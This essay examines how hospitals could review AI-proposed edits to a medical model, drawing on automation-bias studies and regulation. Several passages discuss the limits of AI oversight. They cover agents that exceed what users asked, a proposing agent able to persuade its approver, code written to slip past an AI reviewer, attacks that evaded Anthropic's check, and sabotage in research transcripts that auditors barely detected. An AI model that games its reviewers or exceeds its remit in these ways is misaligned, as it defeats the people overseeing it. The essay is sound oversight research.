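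Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it published the study while making the automated check the default. It gave no false rejection rate for the testers, so readers can't calculate how well they told dangerous commands from safe ones. Its comparison of real sessions is weaker still, because users had chosen their own approval mode and an AI model graded the harm. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't asked for, against 2.4% of those with the automated check.

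An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports a worse result for the check, which missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the AI had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic calls it "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and still advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves. A permanent edit to a medical model is a high-stakes change. The tester study is therefore good evidence about hurried approval of routine requests, and it suggests that careful review of edits could become hurried too.

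### Why reviewers stop looking

One cause is habit. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, approval was automatic, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information. A request to run a file called "setup.py" looks ordinary, but approving it runs whatever the file contains. A reviewer asked to approve a network edit called "age correction, version 7" would know just as little about what it does.

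*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and ignore information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts the clearest experiment in medicine, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

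| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Training in AI doesn't remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT. The doctors' scores were 14 percentage points lower when researchers planted errors in the advice for three of the cases. About 70% of the doctors consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

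Other studies found much less harm. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans on which the AI had sometimes marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Those false marks cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63% to 23%, but very experienced readers stayed at 63%. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and pathologists were misled into adopting its error in only 12. These experts were judging the kind of image they had spent years learning to read. A senior surgeon reviewing a model edit is an expert on the patients but a beginner at judging edits, so it isn't clear whether the surgeon would resemble the experienced or the inexperienced readers.

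Time pressure may not make reviewers defer to wrong suggestions more often. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, saw an AI's estimate, and could then revise their own. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one. This was equally common with and without time pressure, but the errors were larger under pressure. There were few such cases, so the comparison is only descriptive.

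The last cause is that harmful edits are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a visual search experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to answer that nothing was there, but there was no consistent change in their ability to tell targets from other things. The researchers found no sign that professionals were immune. Small studies reported the biggest shifts, so the average shift may be too high.

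After months of seeing sound edits, a reviewer may become less suspicious and miss more harmful ones, even if they can still tell the two apart as well as before. Suppose a reviewer at first rejects 60% of harmful edits and 10% of sound ones, which is a d′ (a measure of how well they distinguish the two) of about 1.5. If they later reject only 1% of sound edits and their d′ stays the same, they catch only 21% of harmful ones.

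### What an approval rate can't reveal

Reviewers are partly right to become less suspicious. If 2% of proposed edits are harmful, a reviewer who approves everything is right 98% of the time. The table shows what four reviewers would do with 1,000 edits, of which 20 are harmful.

| Reviewer | Edits approved | Harmful edits approved | Sound edits rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
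| Approves everything | 1,000 | 20 | 0 | 98.0% |
| Rejects 26 edits at random | 974 | 19 or 20 | 25 or 26 | about 95.5% |
| Catches 60% of harmful edits, rejects 10% of sound ones | 890 | 8 | 98 | 89.4% |
| Catches 80% of harmful edits, rejects 1% of sound ones | 974 | 4 | 10 | 98.6% |

The best reviewer in the table and the one who rejects at random both approve 97.4% of edits. A high approval rate with a few rejections therefore doesn't prove that review is either nominal or real. For example, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated approver for its coding agent approved 713 of 720 requests (99%) in a typical sample, but refused 90% of artificial test cases in which the agent overstepped.

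The reviewer who catches 60% of harmful edits has the lowest share of correct decisions, but may still be worth having if harmful edits do enough damage. Colleagues, though, will think the reviewer's rejections are nearly always wrong, because 98 of the 110 are mistakes. A hospital that judges reviewers by how often their rejections are justified will push them towards approving everything.

It takes a long time to identify a bad reviewer from ordinary records. There is a 36% chance that none of 50 edits is harmful, in which case approving all of them is correct.

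### A case built by the proposer

Barez's agent explains the fault, writes the edit, predicts the side effects and runs the tests, so the human reviewer is assessing a case built by the agent that proposed the edit. Foresight Institute's *Fazl Barez* (2026) describes the project now under way in similar terms, with experts consulting a system that also fixes the errors "with minimal side effects".

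The case can mislead reviewers even if the agent is honest. Suppose the agent prepares 20 candidate edits, each of which would give 10% of frail patients an unsafe dose. It tests each edit on a separate sample of 60 frail patients and picks the one with the fewest unsafe doses. Each edit will produce six on average, but there is about a two-in-three chance that the best of the 20 will produce two or fewer by luck. The agent will then accurately report a test result of about 3% or less, although the true rate is at least three times as high. Testing the chosen edit again on 60 new patients would probably reveal the problem, but an agent that wants its edit approved has little reason to suggest it.

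Trębacz and colleagues see a similar conflict in coding agents. An agent whose job is to finish a task may treat approval as another obstacle, so OpenAI gives the decision to a separate agent. Anthropic goes further and hides the coding agent's messages from its automated check, so that the agent can't talk the check into a bad decision. The check sees only what the user asked for and what the agent is about to do. When Anthropic tried including the agent's messages and the results of its earlier actions, the check got worse at spotting actions that went too far.

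Surgeons can't do without explanations so easily, because they can't interpret an edit to billions of weights on its own. They could still look at independent test results before reading the agent's argument. Reading the full record of the proposer's work may not be enough either. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that AI-assisted auditors with a researcher's full record and report barely beat chance at telling whether the work had been corrupted.

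### Independent tests

The most direct remedy is for someone other than the proposer to test the edit on cases the proposer has never seen. This removes the element of chance in the example above. The search by Pope and colleagues for unexpected differences between two models helps because it doesn't start from the proposer's list of side effects. In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) proposes an AI assistant, not yet built, that would turn a question about a model into a short program that a person could run to check the answer. A surgeon could ask whether the edited model treats frail patients differently, and an engineer could run the test without having to trust the assistant's answer.

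Even a second opinion from other AI models can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed cases with advice from ChatGPT that was sometimes deliberately wrong. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three models from different families. Those doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The trial tested both additions together, so the traffic light may account for only part of the improvement.

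It is hard to make a second set of tests independent of the proposer's. If each set catches 80% of harmful edits, together they catch 96% when their misses are unrelated, but only 80% when they miss the same edits. The combined rate could easily be closer to 80% if two agents run on the same model or two teams use the same patient records.

### Automated screening, with people for the hard cases

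An automated check isn't subject to boredom, and in Anthropic's study its block rate stayed flat however long the session had lasted. It can also spare reviewers most of the sound edits. Suppose 20 of 1,000 edits are harmful, and a check flags 80% of the harmful edits and 5% of the sound ones. It would send 65 edits to a reviewer, 16 of them harmful. About one in four of the edits the reviewer saw would be harmful, instead of one in 50, which should also make the reviewer less likely to miss harmful edits because they are rare.

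But the surgeon would never see four of the 20 harmful edits. If the surgeon can overrule the check and catches 60% of the harmful edits it flags, the two together would stop only about 10. Rejecting everything the check flags would stop 16, but it would also reject 49 sound edits instead of about five. A hospital that reserves human review for the hard cases has to decide whether reviewers may approve a flagged edit, and on what evidence.

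Experiments have found different gains in accuracy from adding human reviewers to an AI. At Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had an AI and members of the public check facts in 1,918 sentences. The AI was right 87.7% of the time. Giving people the 280 sentences on which it was least confident raised the combined accuracy to 89.3%, because people were right on 71.3% of those and the AI on only 60.5%. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried the same method on a wider range of questions and gained only 0.4 percentage points. Their AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was a poor guide to which cases needed a person. For this method to work on model edits, an automated check would have to give low confidence scores to the harmful ones, and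 nobody has shown that it would.

### Reviewing plans and limiting volume

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, describes tools that ask users to approve a plan once instead of approving every step. For a model edit, the surgeon could approve the intended change, the patients it should affect, the largest acceptable side effects and the list of tests before the agent writes anything. These are medical questions that a surgeon is well placed to answer. Because the limits are set first, the agent can't adjust them to fit its results.

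A good plan can still lead to a harmful edit. Zavattari and colleagues planned their edits carefully, but their predictions about which would work were often wrong. Someone or something therefore has to compare the finished edit with the plan. There is also no evidence yet that people catch harmful plans more often than harmful steps, since Anthropic planted only commands, not plans.

The testers' catch rate fell during a session, which indirectly supports limiting the number of reviews. But even early in a session they missed 83% of the dangerous commands, so a limit alone would not make review reliable. It would, however, force a hospital to account for the time reviews take. If a proper review takes four hours, 1,000 edits take 4,000 hours, which is more than two people's full-time work for a year. A surgeon who spends half a day a week on reviews could review about 46 edits a year. A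 limit would also tempt proposers to pack several corrections into one edit, which would make each edit harder to judge, so the hospital would need a rule against that too.

### Planted edits as a standing check

Airports already test their screeners during ordinary work. A system called Threat Image Projection adds a fake gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag and tells screeners at once if they spot it. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard have to retrain. A hospital could test its reviewers the same way by planting harmful edits among the real ones, as long as the planted edits never reach the model that advises patients. It wouldn't need many to find a reviewer who approves everything, because someone who catches 60% of harmful edits would miss four planted ones in a row only about one time in 40.

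Planted cases may also make people better at finding real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls. Only a tenth of the ordinary displays contained a T. The students found more of these rare Ts, without more false alarms, when the researchers added either 50 displays known to contain a T or a block of 50 in which half did, and revealed the answers afterwards. A later experiment suggested that this worked mainly because targets came to seem more common. If one real edit in 50 were harmful, adding 50 harmful planted edits to 1,000 real ones would raise the rate to about one in 15.

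Planting faults mainly helps reviewers catch faults of the same kind, though. When students had to look for both Ts and Os, planting mostly one letter did little to help them find the other. A hospital that planted only dangerous doses might train its surgeons to look at doses and overlook a bias against women. It should vary the faults, including some unlike any it has planted before.

Feedback can also backfire. In the analysis by Caruso and colleagues, people who learned after every case whether they had been right became even more inclined to say that nothing was there, probably because nearly all the feedback confirmed that answer. It may be better to give surgeons feedback on the planted edits but not congratulate them for each sound edit they approve.

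### AI assistance for the reviewer

OpenAI has the most experience of AI-assisted review on a large scale. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a model that reviews every proposed change to the company's code and comments where it finds a likely fault. Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. The developers deliberately accepted more missed faults in exchange for fewer false alarms, because people stop using a tool that keeps interrupting them for nothing. In their formula, a comment is worth making if this is positive:

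$$P(\text{correct})\,C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{checking}} - P(\text{incorrect})\,C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

Each $C$ is a cost. If checking a comment takes an hour, a false alarm wastes another, and a correct comment saves four, a comment is worth raising only if it is right more than 40% of the time. If a correct warning about a medical edit prevents harm worth 100 hours, it needs to be right only 2% of the time. A review assistant should therefore raise many more doubtful warnings about medical edits than about ordinary code. However, the formula leaves out the risk that surgeons will learn to ignore the warnings.

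Trębacz (2025) said in a talk that people were starting to rely on the AI's approval as proof that code was safe. Even very experienced engineers found it hard to judge the AI's comments on code they hadn't written. Trębacz described spending an hour on a comment that seemed wrong before realising it was right. A person reviewing edits to a neural network's internals would usually be in a worse position than those engineers. OpenAI's AI reviewer uses the same underlying model that writes much of the code, so the writer could learn to produce code that the reviewer doesn't question. So far, the reviewer has been about as effective on AI-written code as on human-written code.

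How much an AI assistant helps people depends heavily on what it shows them. Jain and colleagues found that people relied too heavily on an assistant that gave its verdict, reasoning and confidence. They did better when it showed only search results and quoted evidence, and the combined accuracy of people and AI reached 91.3%. But as people improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of assistance became harmful. Xu and colleagues found that showing the AI's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy on hard questions from 28.4% to 38.3%, mostly because they adopted correct suggestions. Accuracy did not improve significantly when the AI was wrong. Reviewing edits, by contrast, depends on noticing when a convincing proposal is wrong.

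### Where the trust goes

One objection to all these remedies is that they move trust elsewhere. Instead of trusting the proposer, the surgeon has to trust the independent tester, the automated check, or whoever chose the planted edits. If the check approves 935 edits that no person sees, the hospital is mostly relying on the check rather than the surgeon's judgement, and the surgeon's sign-off on the results may be only a formality.

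Moving trust can still be worthwhile if it moves to something easier to test. Engineers can run an automated check on thousands of planted edits overnight and repeat the test after every update, while measuring one surgeon's catch rate takes months. But the test cases have to stay secret from the people who build the check. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, showed Anthropic some attacks that had got past Anthropic's check, and Anthropic strengthened the check against them. On a set of attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught only about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. A hospital that tested its check only on faults the builders already knew about would have expected a much bigger improvement.

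## Who should review edits, and with what authority

Even with good tests, a hospital must choose who has final authority over an edit. Barez gives that authority to the doctor who requested the edit. Other writers would involve technical experts. Regulators in medicine and banking have long-standing rules about who may approve a change to a model.

### Doctors and engineers

Barez complains that machine learning researchers do interpretability research mainly for one another and leave out the people who use AI systems and know when those systems fail. In one example, a model attributes a patient's tiredness to iron deficiency, which is common at that age. The GP knows that the patient belongs to a small group in which this assumption is wrong. Barez argues that nobody could learn this by studying activations alone.

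This is a strong argument for letting doctors say what is wrong with a model, but a weaker one for letting them approve the repair. The GP spots the mistake because it concerns a patient they know, but the edit's side effects can affect patients in another department. In the surgery case, the edit led the model to recommend full doses of a heart drug for frail people with kidney disease. A hospital pharmacist would probably see that danger sooner than a surgeon, and no single specialist is an expert in everything a language model gives advice on.

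Experts also disagree. Barez specifies a correction as a question with the answer the model's internals should give, such as "Is hair color influencing the decision?" and "No". He suggests that 20 experts could each improve their own copy of a model and later combine their lists of corrections. That would work for hair colour, because all 20 would give the same answer. If the question is how much a patient's age should count, they may give different answers, and somebody has to choose between them.

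A harder problem is that experts can share a mistake. If the surgeons at one hospital tend to take women's pain less seriously, they won't notice the same bias in a model, and they might even "correct" a model that lacks it. Barez judges explanations by whether experts catch errors, but such a test can't reveal errors shared by the experts and whoever wrote the test.

Technical reviewers would catch other problems. In Barez's hair-colour example, engineers adjust the model's weights until the investigator, the program that reads its activations, answers "No". The system then checks the edit by asking the same investigator the same question. The model could pass because the edit changed the activations the investigator reads, even if hair colour still affects the advice. Barez plans other tests that might reveal this. But a surgeon who reads that the investigator no longer detects hair colour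 has no obvious reason to doubt the edit, while an interpretability researcher would want to change the hair colour in some records and see whether the advice changes.

But that researcher might not know that the new dose is dangerous. General experience with machine learning isn't enough either, since Labarta and colleagues studied eight researchers and engineers, and only one understood what their editing tool did.

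Ditz and colleagues describe dividing the oversight of medical AI between one person who monitors the system's technical functions across all cases and doctors who judge individual answers. This division suits everyday use better than edits. A side effect of an edit shows up as a pattern across many cases, which an engineer is trained to find, but only a clinician can say whether the pattern matters. The two would need to review the same results together.

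### How a mixed panel should decide

A panel needs a rule for combining its members' opinions. Suppose each of three reviewers catches 60% of harmful edits and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. Under majority voting, the panel catches

$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 65\%$$

of harmful edits. If any member can veto an edit, it catches $1 - 0.4^3 = 94\%$. The last column of the table covers harm that only one member has the training to recognise. That member still catches 60% of such edits, but the other two reject them only as often as they reject sound ones.

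| Rule | Harmful edits stopped | Sound edits rejected | Harmful edits stopped if only one member can recognise the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 65% | 3% | 12% |
| Any member can veto | 94% | 27% | 68% |

Majority voting works reasonably well when everyone can see the same problems, but it defeats the purpose of a mixed panel. A pharmacist who recognised the unsafe doses would usually lose the vote to a surgeon and an engineer who didn't.

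The veto also leads the panel to reject more than a quarter of sound edits. A hospital could reduce this problem by treating a veto as a demand for evidence. The pharmacist would name the patients at risk and a test that would show whether the concern is justified, and the edit could be resubmitted if it passed. These figures are optimistic, because real reviewers read the same review sheet and will tend to miss the same things.

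### Herrmann's split between users and technical experts

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, distinguishes an *intervention*, a temporary correction after which the system returns to normal, from a *reconfiguration*, which changes the system permanently. Barez conflates the two. Herrmann gives the example of lorry drivers who switch off an automatic braking system because it brakes needlessly when cars join the motorway, and then sometimes forget to switch it back on. A button that paused the system briefly would be better. If drivers pressed it at every junction, that would be a reason to reconfigure the system.

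When users keep making the same correction, Herrmann sees several ways to make it permanent. Users can make small adjustments themselves, or propose a change and leave it to the technical experts responsible for the system. The AI system can also suggest changes, which those experts can review. Herrmann wants people to make the final decision, with help from those who intervene most often.

In the hospital, a surgeon would start by overriding the advice for the 72-year-old and recording why, which would leave every other patient's advice unchanged. If several surgeons did this 30 times in three months, the engineers would have good reason to consider an edit and real cases to test it on. Under Barez's plan, one conversation with one doctor can lead to a permanent change.

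I expect Herrmann's route to produce fewer bad edits, but it is slower, and in the meantime patients whose surgeons don't question the model get poor advice. Thirty overrides may also reflect a prejudice that the surgeons share. An engineer who carries out an edit has a stake in it, so a different engineer should review it.

Herrmann is most useful on authority. Suppose an AI system warns that a factory pump is about to fail, and an operator thinks the warning is false. Many employees will dare to reject the warning only if their organisation protects or encourages such decisions. Herrmann therefore wants managers to settle who may intervene and under what conditions, and wants colleagues and supervisors to give people credit for intervening. Herrmann derived this scheme from theory rather than evidence, and notes that nobody has yet built a complete system of this kind to study.

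### Medical devices: approving a change before anyone makes it

In the United States, a company that wants to make a significant change to a medical device normally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For devices that use AI, it can get permission for some changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. The current official advice is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which dates from August of that year. It recommends the same three parts as the FDA's December 2024 version:

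- A description of modifications, which sets out the specific changes the company plans and how the device should perform after them.
- A modification protocol, which explains how the company will develop, test and introduce each change, and fixes the pass marks in advance.
- An impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the company will limit the risks.

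The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorises both, the company can make the listed changes without asking again, provided it follows the protocol. A significant change that isn't in the plan, or that doesn't follow the protocol, will probably need a new submission. According to the FDA, missing a pass mark can count as a departure from the plan, and selling a device after such a departure can lead to seizure or a court order. The FDA's recommendations aren't binding, although the law behind them is. Changes too small to need permission only require the usual records.

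For the surgery model, the company might state in an entry that it will reduce the weight on age, and that unsafe drug advice must not rise by more than two percentage points in any of a dozen named groups. If frail patients with kidney disease were one of the groups, the edit that raised their unsafe doses from 5% to 25% would fail. Nobody would have to stand up to a colleague to stop it, because the company and the FDA would have agreed on the limit before anyone had a result to defend.

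Under the plan, the FDA approves the change based on a prediction, but the company may introduce it only if the measured results pass. A bad prediction therefore does little harm unless it leads the company to leave a group off the list.

Another safeguard applies to devices that are cleared because they resemble one already on sale. If the older device has a change plan, the new device must match the version from before any planned changes. This makes it harder for a series of small changes to lower the standard.

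The main limitation is that the company has to foresee the change. A fault that a surgeon discovers next month won't be in the plan, and an entry such as "correct any bias that a doctor reports" would hardly be specific. The plan also belongs to the manufacturer, so a hospital that bought the model couldn't use the plan to authorise its own edits. Barez's system, in which doctors correct whatever they notice, would mostly fall outside the plan.

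### Banks: effective challenge

The US Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) told banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who could get a model changed. Effective challenge depended on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. In general, reviewers were not supposed to be responsible for building or using the model, or to have a stake in whether it passed.

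The surgeon in Barez's plan would fail this test because they asked for the edit and intend to use the result. But the Federal Reserve also accepted that developers and users are sometimes the best people to do some of the checking, as long as someone independent critically reviews their work and does further checks. That seems right for model edits too. The surgeon could judge the before-and-after answers, but someone else would have to approve the edit.

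On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced the 2011 text with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps the concept of effective challenge, which now requires expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to bring about change. The definition no longer includes incentives, but the guidance addresses them in a warning about conflicts of interest between the people who build models and those who check them.

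The new text is weaker in other ways. It lets the frequency of reviews vary, whereas the old one called for reviewing every model at least once a year. The Federal Reserve won't criticise a bank merely for not following the new text, although it can still act against unsafe practices. The text also excludes generative and agentic AI, so it doesn't cover an edit to a bank's language model. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from one of the other agencies, announced a plan to ask for information on how banks use such systems. The definition is still a good test for a hospital to borrow, but no bank regulator currently applies it to edits like these.

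### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, a law adopted in 2024, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when something is wrong, interpret its output correctly, override it, and stop it. Companies must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

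Awareness is a modest goal, given that doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still did much worse when researchers planted errors in the AI's advice. Article 26 adds that organisations using these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires overseers to have no stake in the outcome, a condition American bank regulators have treated as essential since 2011.

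Article 14 of the Act is mainly about people who oversee a system's everyday output. Edits come under Article 43, which requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that keep learning after release, changes the company set out in its original documents don't count as substantial. This exemption is close to the FDA's approach and has the same difficulty with faults nobody foresaw.

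Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which the EU published on 24 July and which came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*) and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*). A surgery model that counts as a medical device would normally fall under the later date.

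### Green's objection

Rules like these assume that people can do what the rules require. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that this assumption is mostly false. Green cites evidence that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong.

Green also argues that such policies can do harm. An agency that wants to use a flawed algorithm would otherwise have to defend it. If the law requires a human check, the agency can point to the reviewer, who takes much of the blame when something goes wrong. A hospital could use its surgeons in the same way. Saying that a senior surgeon approved every edit sounds reassuring, even if the surgeon never had a realistic chance of spotting the unsafe doses.

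Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review the case and reject it. Under the same rule for model edits, a hospital would have to show that its reviewers catch harmful edits before it relied on their approval. No hospital could do that today, because nobody seems to have tested whether reviewers catch such edits.

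Human reviewers can be useful even if they catch few errors. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, lists other roles for them, such as slowing a process down or taking responsibility for it. Requiring a reviewer's signature might be worthwhile simply because it forces the proposer to write a proper review sheet. That is a reason to keep the reviewer, but it doesn't make the reviewer a safeguard against bad edits.

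In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux accepts that overseers are unreliable but draws a different conclusion. Democracies have long dealt with fallible officials by building distrust into their institutions, and Laux wants to treat overseers the same way. For edits, that could mean panels instead of single reviewers, and limited terms. I don't think this conflicts with Green, since a hospital would still need evidence that its panel worked.

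The most serious reply is that waiting for evidence also harms people. If the hospital sees 500 healthy patients over 75 each year, and the edit would raise the share whom the model recommends for surgery from 40% to 70%, a year's delay means 150 of them miss out on a recommendation. However, adding an instruction to the prompt would help 120 of those 150 while the hospital gathered evidence, and would avoid the edit's unsafe doses.

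Green's demand is also easier to meet for edits than for most government decisions, because a hospital can test its reviewers with planted edits without putting patients at risk. It seems reasonable to require this test before anyone makes permanent edits to a medical model.

### Who could refuse the surgery edit

The table applies these tests to the people who might review the edit that reduces the weight on age.

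| Person | Grounds for refusing | Power to stop the edit | Personal cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon who asked for it | It doesn't correct the advice, or changes it for the wrong patients | Full, under Barez's plan | Has to go on using a model they have complained about |
| Hospital pharmacist | Unsafe doses | None, unless the hospital grants a veto | Holds up a senior colleague's request |
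| Engineer on the team that proposed it | Wrong component, or too few tests | Usually only advice | Finds fault with the team's own work |
| Independent interpretability researcher | Wrong component, or tests that depend on the proposer | Whatever the hospital agrees to | Small, unless future work depends on saying yes |
| FDA, if the model is a regulated device | The change is outside the authorised plan | Legal | Small, but it depends on what the manufacturer reports |

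Barez's plan lets only the surgeon approve or refuse the edit, although the surgeon has the most to gain from approving it and isn't the best person to recognise its worst side effect. The pharmacist can't refuse the edit, despite having the best grounds to do so.

Reviewers also face pressure to approve edits because people notice a wrongly blocked edit sooner than a wrongly approved one. If the pharmacist blocks a sound edit, the surgeon will know within days and will probably complain, whereas months could pass before anyone connects the unsafe doses with the harmful edit the pharmacist let through.

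A better arrangement would require the surgeon's agreement and also give the pharmacist and an independent researcher a veto. The medical director could overrule a veto only by giving written reasons, and would be answerable for any harm of the kind the reviewer warned about. The hospital would count reviews as part of the working week and would not penalize reviewers for vetoes that later tests showed to be unnecessary.

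Withdrawing an edit should be much easier than approving one. Any of these reviewers, or the doctor on duty at night, should be able to order a return to the last safe version without calling a meeting. If that turns out to be a mistake, the hospital can restore the edit the next morning.
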